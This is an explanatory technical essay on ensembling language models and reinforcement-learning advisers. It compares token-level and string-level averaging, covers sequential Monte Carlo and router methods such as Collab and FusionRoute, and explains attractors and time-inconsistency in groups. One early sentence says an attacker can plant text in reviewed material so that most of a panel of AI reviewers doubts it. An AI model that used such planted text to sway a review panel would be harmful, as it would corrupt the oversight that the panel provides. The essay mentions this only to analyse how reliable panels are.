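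How independent a member's judgments are of each other depends largely on the prompt. If a model judges all the criteria in one answer, its general impression of the work may affect each judgment. That would reduce contradictions whether or not the impression was right. Asking about each criterion in a separate conversation removes this influence, but then nothing keeps the model's answers consistent with each other. All the calculations above assume that each member's answers are consistent, but language models have already given inconsistent forecasts. List notes that excluding inconsistent members makes contradictions in the group less likely, so the estimates are probably too low in this respect.

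The competence assumption is the hardest to check, because the thresholds apply to accuracy on the task at hand, not average accuracy on a benchmark. A model that averages 90% may be right 99% of the time on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, and a large panel would contradict itself on the hard ones. An attacker can also create such tasks by adding text to the material under review that makes most members doubt one thing or another.

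## Mixing language models one token at a time

A panel of reviewers votes on a few questions written in advance. When two language models write a text together, the system has to settle a new question at every token, and the models supply probabilities instead of votes. The system can average or multiply these probabilities, either one token at a time or over whole texts.

Let p_k(y | x) be the probability that model k gives to token y after the text x. A token-level average gives y the probability

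Σ_k w_k p_k(y | x)

where w_k is the weight of model k and the weights add up to 1. A token-level product multiplies the models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The average leaves some chance for every token that any model might write. The product favors tokens that have a high probability in all the models, and a single zero rules a token out.

A model's probability for a complete text, or string, is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. A string-level average is the weighted average of the models' probabilities for each string. A string-level product multiplies those probabilities and rescales the results once, over all possible strings. Averaging or multiplying at each token instead does not, in general, give the same results.

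### Averaging

Suppose a text consists of two tokens, each either L or R. At each step, Model A picks L with probability 0.9 and Model B picks R with probability 0.9. The two models have equal weight.

| Text | Model A | Model B | String-level average | Token-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 81% | 1% | 41% | 25% |
| LR | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| RL | 9% | 9% | 9% | 25% |
| RR | 1% | 81% | 41% | 25% |

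Each model and the string-level average produce a mixed text (LR or RL) 18% of the time. The token-level average gives L and R equal chances at both steps, so half of its texts are mixed. The gap grows with length. Each model and the string-level average produce texts of ten identical tokens about 35% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the token-level average.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that drawing a token from a weighted average of several models' distributions is the same as choosing one model at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and drawing the token from that model alone. By the same reasoning, averaging over whole strings is the same as choosing one model at the start and using it to generate the whole text, whereas averaging at the token level means choosing a model again for every token.

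A system can still write token by token and get the string-level average if it adjusts the models' weights after each token. Suppose the first token is L. A starts with L nine times as often as B, so if a single model were writing the text, it would be A with probability 90%. The system should therefore give A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1 for the second token. The probability of another L is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which brings the chance of a mixed text back to 18%.

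In general, Bayes' rule gives model k this weight after the text x:

w_k(x) = w_k p_k(x) / Σ_j w_j p_j(x)

This is exact. Under the string-level average, the probability of y after x is the probability of x followed by y, divided by the probability of x:

Σ_k w_k p_k(x) p_k(y | x) / Σ_j w_j p_j(x)

That is an average of the models' next-token distributions, weighted by w_k(x). A system that keeps the weights equal throughout ignores evidence in the text so far about which model likely wrote it.

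The idea predates large language models. *Beyond Word N-Grams* uses it to combine many simple models that predict the next word, and cites proofs that a mixture weighted by past performance predicts no worse than any single member. The weights show which model predicts best when the text comes from outside, but when the system writes the text itself, they mostly reflect which model happened to supply the first few tokens, so they don't favor the model that writes better.

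The weights also become lopsided quickly. After ten Ls, the odds that A is the writer are about 3.5 billion to one, and B has almost no influence on the eleventh token. The string-level average keeps a text consistent in style and plan by leaving almost all of it to one model, so it does little to combine the strengths of two models within one answer.

### Multiplying

With products, the trouble comes from later tokens. Suppose the first token is a or b, and Models 1 and 2 both give each a probability of 0.5. After a, Model 1 gives c a probability of 0.9 and d a probability of 0.1, while Model 2 gives the reverse. After b, both models give c 0.9 and d 0.1.

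| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | String-level product | Token-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 45% | 5% | 9% | 25% |
| ad | 5% | 45% | 9% | 25% |
| bc | 45% | 45% | 81% | 49% |
| bd | 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

The string-level product starts with a only 18% of the time, because the models can't agree on how to continue after it. The token-level product starts with a 50% of the time, since nothing about the first token by itself gives a reason to avoid it. By the time the disagreement shows, the system has already written a. (Many systems use the geometric mean, which here is the square root of the product. The string-level figure is then 37.5%, and the token-level figure is still 50%.)

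The string-level product gives the next token y a probability proportional to

Π_k p_k(y | x) × Σ_z Π_k p_k(z | xy)

where z runs over every way of finishing the text. The first factor is the token-level product. The second measures how far the models will agree on the rest, and the token-level product leaves it out. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after b.

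This makes the product much harder to correct than the average. To weight an average correctly, the system only has to keep a running total for each model, because the right weights depend on text that already exists. Correcting a product requires summing over every possible continuation, and ordinary text has far too many.

Only one of the two methods fails in each example. In the L and R example, multiplying gives every text a probability of 25%, whether it is done token by token or over whole texts. In the a and b example, averaging gives the same result either way.

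Statisticians encountered this split long ago when combining experts' opinions. They call a weighted average a linear pool and a weighted product a logarithmic pool. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), a linear pool gives different results depending on whether the experts take new data into account before or after pooling. A logarithmic pool avoids this if its weights add up to 1, but it gives different results depending on whether the probabilities of separate events are added up before or after pooling. No formula avoids both problems, apart from always copying one expert. Writing a text one token at a time runs into both problems, because the probability of a first token is a sum over all the texts that begin with it, and once chosen, the token works like new data.

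Other results explain why each method works in one of the examples. *Combining Evidence* (2022) states that a linear pool remains an average after new data arrive, but with different weights. The weights stay the same if the experts gave the observed event equal probabilities, a case that *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) uses to characterize linear pooling. Models 1 and 2 each gave both a and b a probability of 0.5, so averaging them does no harm. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that with a logarithmic pool, ruling out some possibilities leaves the ratios among the others unchanged. The token-level product therefore gets the second token right once the first is fixed.

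Some statisticians reply that a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief, so nobody should expect it to behave like one. This is a fair answer for a committee's forecast, but it is less convincing for a text, which people will read as if it had a single author.

### Physicists who are also authors

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a real model. They gave GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were likely after both. They collected 200 completions using a search guided by the token-level product, then calculated the probability of each under the token-level and string-level products, rescaling the string-level probabilities to sum to 1 over the 200.

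Compared with the string-level product, the token-level product gave too much probability to completions like "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, so the token-level product gives it a high probability, even though few whole completions that begin with "a" are likely under both.

To see which version came closer to the intended meaning, the researchers also gave GPT-2 the opening "My favorite physicist and author is". The string-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the probabilities from this joint prompt, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference is large, but it comes from one pair of prompts on an old model. It was also an easy case for the string-level product, since the researchers only had to compare 200 completions.

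### Sequential Monte Carlo

For ordinary use, Chan and colleagues approximate the string-level product with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that writes several drafts side by side and keeps track of how well the models agree on each. For the product, it works like this:

1. Start with M empty drafts, each with a weight of 1.
2. Add one token to each draft, drawn from the token-level product.
3. Multiply each draft's weight by the models' agreement at that step, which is the sum over all tokens of the product of their probabilities.
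4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw M drafts from the current ones in proportion to their weights. Heavy drafts may then appear several times and light ones may disappear. Give all the new drafts the same weight.
5. Continue until every draft is finished, then choose one with a probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose that in the a and b example, five of ten drafts start with a and five start with b. After the first token, all ten have the same weight. At the second token, the system multiplies the weight of each draft that starts with a by 0.18 and the weight of each draft that starts with b by 0.82. The drafts that start with a then have 18% of the total weight, exactly as the string-level product requires.

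In practice the first tokens won't divide so neatly, so a few drafts give only an approximation, which improves with more drafts. With a single draft, the weights make no difference and the method reduces to the token-level product. The drafts also help only if they differ. If all ten begin with a, the system can't select b, even if b would have been better.

The same procedure works for other ways of combining probabilities if the weights are adjusted to match. Chan and colleagues tested four: the minimum of the models' probabilities, the product (as a geometric mean), the average and the maximum. The minimum and product favor text to which every model gives a high probability, while the average and maximum keep anything that any one model might write. When the models split text into tokens differently, the system works with bytes, the units in which computers store characters.

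The tests used three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. The researchers combined either two prompts for the same model or two models with the same prompt. They used 100 questions per task, ten drafts and five repetitions. Accuracy here is the share of the final weight that lies on correct answers. These are the percentages for Llama with two prompts:

| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
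|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Filling in a data format | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| School math problems | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

The consensus-seeking rules did better than the other two on every task, though they didn't always beat the better prompt. None of the four rules helped on multiple-choice questions with any of the models. On the math problems, the product raised Phi's accuracy from 15.4% to 33.1%, but Qwen's fell from 84.8% with its better prompt to 79.1% or less under every rule. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining helps most when both members do moderately well on the same questions, and helps little when one already succeeds or both fail.

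The table doesn't show whether the gains come from working with whole strings or simply from using a minimum or a product. An appendix compares each rule at the token level with the same rule under sequential Monte Carlo. For Phi on the word-sorting task, the results with their 95% confidence intervals were:

| Rule | Token level | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 26.6 ± 3.6 | 29.0 ± 1.3 |
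| Product | 26.2 ± 1.6 | 28.5 ± 1.1 |
| Average | 26.0 ± 0.9 | 27.3 ± 1.0 |
| Maximum | 26.0 ± 1.8 | 26.1 ± 1.0 |

Phi's better prompt alone scored 26.2%, so token-level mixing gained almost nothing. Sequential Monte Carlo added a little over two points with the minimum and product rules, but the intervals overlap. Accuracy with those two rules also tended to rise as the number of drafts went from one to a few, which is further evidence of a gain, and it stayed stable beyond ten. Skipping step 4 hardly changed the results, so most of the benefit seems to come from weighting the drafts.

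These improvements are modest compared with the gap between 0.958 and 0.090 in the GPT-2 test. A sorting task has only one correct answer, so two sensible prompts rarely favor different good texts, and the string-level method may have less to correct.

Combining models token by token is also slower than running one model. On the data-format task, Llama alone took a third of a second per answer, the token-level combination took 1.9 seconds, and ten drafts took 4.6 seconds. Two models that use different tokens have to work in bytes, and they took between 76 and 155 seconds.

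### Can an average beat its best member?

At the string level it can't, because a string-level average only picks which model will answer. Chan and colleagues point out that its expected accuracy is therefore the weighted average of its members' accuracies. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, an equal average is right 70% of the time. The same holds for any other property that can be checked in a finished text. If the models write something unsafe 1% and 3% of the time, an equal average does so 2% of the time.

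Chan and colleagues use this limit to explain why two token-level averaging methods scored below the average of their members in the tests with two different models. But the limit strictly applies only to the string-level average. A token-level average can score higher than its best member or lower than its worst.

A token-level average can do better than either model alone. In a problem with two steps, suppose Model A gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and Model B does the reverse. Each solves the whole problem 45% of the time. A system that chooses a model at random for each step gets each step right 70% of the time and solves the whole problem 49% of the time. The average can also do worse. If LL and RR are both good texts and the mixed ones are bad, Models A and B from the first example each succeed 82% of the time, but their token-level average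 succeeds only 50% of the time.

Real text could be closer to either case, depending on whether each step has a right answer whatever the plan, as each move in the Towers of Hanoi did, or is right only for a particular plan.

### The case for mixing tokens

Most systems that combine models during writing use token-level averages, as the methods listed in the survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) show. In *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for combining models at the token level. Choosing among finished answers can't help if they are all wrong, and an early mistake tends to cause later ones, so it is worth correcting a bad token before the model builds on it.

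The GaC method puts the tokens of all the models into one joint vocabulary, averages the models' probabilities and draws the next token. In June 2024, it combined two of the best open models of the time, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. Each model alone averaged about 68.3% over five benchmarks, and together they reached 71.1%. But the models need to be about equally good. Combining Llama-3-70B with the older Qwen1.5-72B, which averaged 60.6%, gave 68.0%, slightly below Llama alone.

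Yao et al. (2025), in *Determine-Then-Ensemble*, save computation with a method called UniTE, which combines only the most likely tokens from each model.

Even so, the usual methods run every model for every token. Fu and colleagues' system instead applies their proof directly, choosing one model at random for each token and running only that one. This made it 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than running all the models in turn. On school math problems, two small Qwen models that scored 79.8% and 79.4% alone reached 83.1% with ordinary averaging and 83.0% with random choice. On a general knowledge test where one of the two was far weaker, combining them raised or lowered the better model's score by about a point at most. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers tried different weights and reported the best results. The shortcut works only if the system draws tokens at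 random. If it always takes the token with the highest average probability, it has to run all the models to find that token.

So a system can switch between two models at random at every token and still solve more math problems than either model alone. Unlike A and B in the first example, which ignore each other's tokens, real models read the text so far and usually continue it sensibly, whoever wrote it.

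### Mixing at selected tokens

Many tokens hardly matter. Yu and colleagues use the example of a question about which Andean animal has banana-shaped ears, where the answer can begin "It should be" or "The animal is" as long as it goes on to name the llama. A second version of GaC therefore uses one model alone while the probability of its most likely token is above a threshold, such as 50%, and combines it with the others only when that probability falls below the threshold. With Qwen1.5-32B as the main model and Qwen1.5-72B as the second, the system combined the two on 6.3% of tokens. It scored slightly higher than the larger model alone (61.0% against 60.6%) and took about a quarter less time.

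*When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger reason to be selective. It tested models that reason step by step before answering. Combining InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with UniTE at every token gave 59.6% accuracy on a set of competition math problems, compared with 74.8% for the better model alone.

Yun and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to models dividing words differently. One model may write "Sofia" as "So" and "fia", while the other treats it as a single token. If the system adds "So", the second model has to continue from a fragment it would normally never see at that point. It may then produce a garbage character, and the errors build up over a long answer. Yu and colleagues had found that the models they compared divided over 90% of common English words identically, and thought such conflicts negligible. For the three main models in Yun and colleagues'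 tests, the figure was only 40% to 60%.

The SAFE method lets the best model write five tokens at a time while the others check them. It combines the models' probabilities at a token only if the text before it ends where every model would also end a token, and the models disagree about the token. They count as agreeing if the token is every checker's first choice or if its average probability is above one half. When SAFE combines probabilities, it replaces the token if another has a higher average probability, and the best model continues from there. With SAFE, the same two models scored 77.4% on the math problems while combining probabilities at only 3.8% of tokens.

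SAFE can also use a geometric mean when the average is too spread out to give a clear favorite. This variant had the best overall score of those Yun and colleagues compared, but by only 0.3 points.

Mismatched tokens don't explain every failure. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B split more than 99% of common words into the same tokens, but combining them at every token with UniTE lowered the score on school problems from 85.9% to 80.0%, even as it raised the score on competition problems from 49.8% to 54.0%. The tests score only the final answer, so it is unclear whether any of the loss comes from switching between two plans.

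Selective mixing should reduce such switching, since one model writes nearly everything and its plan mostly stays intact. But the system steps in at the tokens where the models disagree, and some of those tokens determine the plan. If the helper model replaces the main model's token there, the main model has to continue with an approach it didn't generate.

*AdaFuse* (2026) works with whole words or groups of words instead of single tokens. While the model is confident, it continues writing. When it is uncertain, the system generates several different continuations and has the models score them. Comparing longer pieces reveals some disagreements that comparing single tokens would miss, but not those that appear only after the piece ends. Another approach chooses one model for each token by forecasting how good the finished text will be.

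### Texts that no member favors

In the L and R example, each model would write LR with a probability of 9%, but the combined system writes it much more often. The result involves no contradiction. It shows the weaker kind of incoherence, like the plan to release three patches that no agent proposed, and this is the usual problem when systems mix probabilities.

Mixing tokens from two models can produce text that violates a constraint, even if each model would satisfy it on its own. Suppose the correct dose of a medicine is half a gram, and one model would write "500 mg" while the other would write "0.5 g". If the system takes "500" from the first and "g" from the second, it writes "500 g", which is a thousand times the correct dose.

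This particular accident is unlikely because the second model, given "500", would almost certainly write "mg". The reviewers' answers, by contrast, are fixed, so the impossibility theorems don't directly apply to models that share a text.

The risk is greater when the text so far fits more than one plan. For example, two models might together write a program that calculates with angles, where one would use degrees and the other radians. If the first lines only introduce a variable called "angle", each model can continue with its own unit, and the finished program may mix the two. How often this happens is unknown. The studies of token mixing described here measure correct answers and speed but don't count contradictions.

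Combining models over whole strings can still produce a text that every member gives a low probability. The string-level average never gives a text a higher probability than the highest any member gives it, but the string-level product can. Suppose one model writes a certain good text 99% of the time, another writes a different good text 99% of the time, and both write the same harmful text the remaining 1% of the time. Neither model ever writes the other's good text, so the product rules out both good texts and the system always writes the harmful one.

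The harm comes from the rescaling, which turns a tiny amount of agreement into certainty. Consensus sampling avoids this by abstaining when the models don't overlap enough. If the designer allows a single attempt and assumes that at least one of these two models is safe, the system returns the harmful text 1% of the time and nothing otherwise.

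## Choosing each action by the agents' own forecasts

Next-token probabilities describe what a model is likely to write, not how good the finished text will be. A system can instead have each member score every available action by forecasting its consequences, and then take the action with the highest total score or the highest single score. These forecasts depend on who will make the later decisions. If a member assumes it will make all the later decisions itself, its scores are wrong whenever the system also follows other members.

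The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards how to act. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The value of a situation is the total reward expected from then on if a given policy is followed, and a value function gives the value of every situation. A Q-value is the total reward expected from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. For example, sacrificing a bishop may have a high Q-value if a grandmaster will play the rest of the game and a low one if a beginner will.

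Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

### Modules with different goals

Programmers originally split reinforcement learners into modules to make learning easier. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit on a five-by-five grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, which makes 15,625 situations. Separate modules for the food and the wolf each have to learn about only 625. At each step, both modules give every move a Q-value, and the usual method picks the move with the highest combined Q-value.

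Adding Q-values makes sense only if the modules measure reward in the same units. If a different programmer wrote the wolf module and made its rewards ten times as large, the rabbit would avoid the wolf and largely neglect the food. When Simpkins and Isbell made this change, the additive system's performance fell.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, treated the modules as voters and showed that no other rule would be ideal either. As Simpkins and Isbell restate the result, no rule for choosing among three or more actions can meet these five conditions:

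- **Universality.** The rule can handle any set of modules.
- **Unanimity.** If every module prefers an action, the rule selects it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The comparison between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- **Scale invariance.** Rescaling one module's Q-values doesn't change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No module gets its way all the time.

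This is a version of Arrow's theorem for modules. Scale invariance extends it from rankings to Q-values because the rule can't compare how strong different modules' preferences are. The impossibility holds only if "rescaling" includes adding a constant to all of a module's scores as well as multiplying them. If rescaling only multiplied the scores and every score were positive, the rule could avoid the impossibility by multiplying the modules' scores for each action and picking the action with the highest product.

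A programmer who writes all the modules can use the same units throughout and give up scale invariance. Simpkins and Isbell instead give up non-dictatorship, following a suggestion by Bhat and colleagues to appoint a "benevolent dictator". Their arbitrator has its own reward, which for the rabbit is 1 for a meal, 0.5 for a safe step without food, and 0 for meeting the wolf. It learns which module to follow in each situation, such as the wolf module when the wolf is near. Making the wolf module's rewards ten times larger did not harm this system, but someone still has to decide how many safe steps a meal is worth.

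### Attractors

Adding Q-values can fail even when the modules use the same units. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call the modules advisers and describe the most common way of training them as egocentric, meaning that each adviser learns its Q-values as if it will choose every later action.

In a simple version of their example, a system can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or wait. Each goal is worth 10 to one adviser and nothing to the other, and reaching either goal ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, the advisers' scores are:

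| Action | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Each adviser gives waiting a score of 9 because it expects to go to its own goal at the next step. They can't both be right, so the system can get at most 9 by waiting a step. But it chooses to wait because the two scores add up to 18. At the next step the scores are the same, so it waits again, and it never earns anything.

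Laroche and colleagues call a situation like this an attractor. The mistake comes from adding up the best result for each adviser, when the system has to choose one action for all of them. For any set of Q-values,

Σ_j max_a Q_j(a) ≥ max_a Σ_j Q_j(a)

where Q_j(a) is adviser j's score for action a. If a covers only the two moves towards a goal, the left side is 20 in the example and the right side is 10. Waiting reduces the 20 by only a tenth, so it still looks better than moving.

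The problem resembles the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. Breaking ties at random would help the donkey but not the system, which scores waiting higher than going to either goal. Waiting can score highest even when one goal is better than the other. If the goals are worth 30 and 10, waiting scores 36 and going to the better goal scores 30.

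An attractor can arise even without an option to wait. Suppose a character in a maze has a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Stepping towards one fruit takes the character further from the other two. If each fruit is worth 1, the total score for such a step is 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³, or about 2.36. Walking into the wall leaves all three fruits at the same distance and scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the character walks into the wall forever.

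Laroche and colleagues saw the same behavior in trained software. In Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man, the player collects fruit in a maze and avoids two ghosts. The system had one adviser for each of the 75 places where a fruit could be. With a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly.

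An attractor produces a result that is bad by every adviser's own standard, though it isn't a logical contradiction. In the two-goal example, going to goal 1 would give Adviser 1 a reward of 10 and leave Adviser 2 no worse off than waiting forever would.

Lowering the discount factor helps because each step of delay then reduces a reward's value more. Laroche and colleagues proved that there are no attractors if the factor is at most 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of actions, provided that actions have predictable effects, every action can be undone and no reward is negative. With four directions to move in, the limit is one-third. But a fruit ten moves away is then worth only about a twenty-thousandth of its full value, so even slight noise in the rewards can hide it. Attractors also can't occur in tasks where no action is worse for any adviser than losing a turn, as in some scheduling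 problems.

Another option is to train the advisers to expect future actions to be random. Their forecasts then all assume the same future, which removes the attractors but makes the advisers too cautious. For example, they would avoid a bridge because someone moving at random would probably fall off it.

The most direct remedy is for each adviser to forecast what the whole system will do, which Laroche and colleagues call empathic planning. Suppose the system would go to goal 1 at the next step. Waiting is then worth 9 to Adviser 1 and nothing to Adviser 2, for a total of 9. Going to goal 1 immediately is worth 10, so the system does that. If every adviser can see the whole situation, this method converges to the best policy for the total reward. There is no such guarantee if each adviser sees only part of the situation, yet programmers often use separate advisers so that each needs to see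 only part. In Pac-Boy, each adviser knew only the player's position and whether its own fruit was still there, and the method still came close to the best possible play.

### Language models that forecast their own continuations

Taking the highest single score also ends the deadlock between the two goals, since going to a goal scores 10 and neither adviser gives waiting more than 9. Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, apply this idea to language models. Their system uses a reward model, a separate program that scores text for qualities such as helpfulness. It chooses each token as follows:

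1. Each language model proposes ten likely next tokens.
2. For each proposed token, the system estimates what score the finished text would get if the model that proposed the token wrote the rest.
3. It subtracts a penalty if that model's predictions differ greatly from those of a reference model.
4. It adds the token with the highest result to the text, and all the models continue from there.

The combination can be better than its members. When a user asked for 10 + 10 + 10 − 30, two models working alone both answered −10, but Collab gave the correct answer, 0. In wider tests, GPT-4 compared Collab's answers with those of each model alone and with whichever of two complete answers the reward model rated higher. Collab won or tied in 50% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the test. Chakraborty and colleagues also report better "coherence", but they measure it by how similar an answer is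 in meaning to the question, so an answer that contradicted itself could still score well.

Each forecast in step 2 leaves out the possibility of switching models later. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FUSIONROUTE* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with a counterexample, in which two models write a six-token text and never choose the same next token. Each of the first two tokens earns a point if it is Model 1's choice, and each of the last four earns a point if it is Model 2's. Using Model 1 for two tokens and then switching to Model 2 would earn all six points.

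But at the start, Model 1 can expect only two points if it writes the whole text, and Model 2 can expect four, so Collab picks Model 2's token. At the second token, Model 1 can expect one point and Model 2 four, so Collab picks Model 2 again. It ends up writing the same text Model 2 would have written alone, which earns four points out of six. For a text of any length with the same proportions, Collab loses a third of the available points.

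The egocentric advisers' scores were too high in total because each was calculated as if that adviser would choose all later actions. Here Model 1's score is too low because it leaves out the possibility that Model 2 could take over and do better.

Collab's mistake is less dangerous than an attractor. If its forecasts are exact and there is no penalty in step 3, its average reward can't be lower than that of its best member. The model that proposed the latest token could always write the rest and get the reward it forecast, so the highest available forecast never falls, on average, as the text grows. The system may still miss an opportunity to combine the models' strengths. This guarantee covers only the reward that the system forecasts, which may be a poor measure of correctness.

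### Choosing the right expert for each token

In the counterexample, the system would have done better if it had scored each token by what an ideal writer could achieve after it. Model 1's first token would then get six points and Model 2's five. Xiong and colleagues take this approach in FusionRoute, where they train a router, itself a language model, to choose one of several expert models for each token. The router learns from good example texts, which stand in for the work of an ideal writer.

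They prove that choosing experts this way works under what they call a global coverage assumption, which requires that after any partial text, at least one expert's next token has an expected value within a small amount Δ of the best possible. A system that always chooses the right expert then loses at most T × Δ over a text of T tokens. If each token can earn up to one point and Δ is 0.001, the loss over 400 tokens is at most 0.4 points.

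The assumption is demanding because "any partial text" includes bad ones that no good writer would produce. A more realistic assumption would cover only partial texts that an ideal writer would produce or that could still lead to a nearly ideal result. Xiong and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 shows that this isn't enough. Even if some sequence of experts would produce a nearly ideal text, no router is guaranteed to find it using only the text so far and the values that an ideal writer could achieve from there.

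The proof works like a combination lock. Suppose there are two experts and the text has 20 tokens. For the first ten tokens, every choice of expert earns about one point per token. Only one sequence of those ten choices lets the experts keep earning points. With any other sequence, they earn almost nothing after the eleventh token, although an ideal writer could still earn full points with tokens that neither expert would choose. The values given to the router are calculated as if the ideal writer will take over, so they are the same for both experts at nearly every step of the first half and don't help the router find the right sequence.

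There are 1,024 possible combinations. For any router, there is at least one that it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of following, and if it fails, it earns about 11 points instead of 20. A router that could try out the experts' continuations might eventually find the right sequence, but the number of possibilities doubles with every two tokens added to the text. The theorem describes a worst case and doesn't show how often such cases occur in ordinary writing.

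As a remedy, FusionRoute adds the router's own scores for each token to those of the chosen expert. This form of token-level product lets the system write tokens that none of the experts favors. Xiong and colleagues tested it with two model families, Llama-3 and the smaller Gemma-2, using one expert in math, one in programming and one in following instructions from each family. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over five benchmarks covering these skills.

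| Method | Llama-3 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| Choosing among whole outputs | 46.6 | 40.8 |
| Collab | 50.2 | 36.0 |
| Router that only chooses experts | 52.2 | 38.4 |
| Single model with the same extra training | 53.6 | 39.4 |
| FusionRoute | 56.6 | 42.6 |

Collab did slightly worse than the best single expert with Llama-3 and clearly worse with Gemma-2. If its forecasts had been exact, it would have scored at least as well as that expert on the reward it was designed to maximize. The likely causes are therefore inaccurate forecasts and a reward model that didn't always score correct answers above incorrect ones.

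In whole-output choice, each expert wrote a complete answer and a reward model picked one. This method beat Collab with Gemma-2 but came last with Llama-3. On one programming benchmark, the Llama-3 experts scored 23%, 34% and 36%, but the answers the reward model picked were right only 21% of the time.

FusionRoute's lead over the best expert partly reflects extra training. Compared with the single model given the same extra training, which is a fairer comparison, FusionRoute scored about three points higher in each model family. But sending each benchmark to the expert that did best on it would give an average of 58.2% for Llama-3 and 44.6% for Gemma-2, higher than FusionRoute in both cases. This calculation uses hindsight, since a real system would have to recognize from the question which expert to use. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit of having several experts comes from choosing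 the right one for the whole task.

All these figures measure accuracy, not coherence. A program that mixes two incompatible plans will probably fail its tests, so some incoherence lowers the scores, but the scores don't distinguish it from ordinary mistakes.

### When members discount the future differently

So far, every member has used the same discount factor. If the factors differ, a group can abandon its own plans even when all the forecasts are correct and each member would have kept to its plan if acting alone.

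In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) give an example with two people who share all their rewards. One has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.8. They choose whichever option has the higher total value.

| Option | Impatient member | Patient member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 the day after tomorrow | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

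If the pair can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10. But if both options are a day further away, they plan to wait for the 15. When tomorrow comes, they face the first choice again and take the 10. Neither member has changed their mind, since the impatient one always wanted the 10 and the patient one always wanted the 15. If "carry out your plans" counts as a constraint, the group is incoherent in the strict sense, because each member's choices respect it but the group's choices violate it.

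Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved that the problem extends beyond adding up values. If members discount at different rates, any method that combines their values into one group measure and respects unanimous preferences must either be inconsistent over time or always follow one member.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the same idea to artificial agents that serve several goals or people. In one example, an agent can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 a day with a factor of 0.9. The total values of four plans are:

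| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the table is the same tomorrow, so the agent puts off work again and ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans. Like the system that waited between two goals, it keeps postponing something it values. Here the agent is wrong about what it will itself want tomorrow, and nobody has made a false forecast about a member's own choices.

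Pitis proved that no method can avoid such reversals for all possible members if the group's preferences depend only on the present situation. The proof also assumes that the group follows the standard rules of expected utility and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The conflict disappears if all members have the same discount factor.

It also disappears if the group keeps track of how much time has passed. After each step, the system multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor. After a day, the impatient member's weight falls to 0.5 and the patient member's falls to 0.8. Taking 10 immediately is then worth 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.8 = 13, and waiting for 15 is worth 7.5 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.8 = 13.35. These are the same totals as the day before, so the pair wait as planned. In the other example, the weights after one day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for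 work. Starting work immediately is then worth 2.70, and playing for another day first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work.

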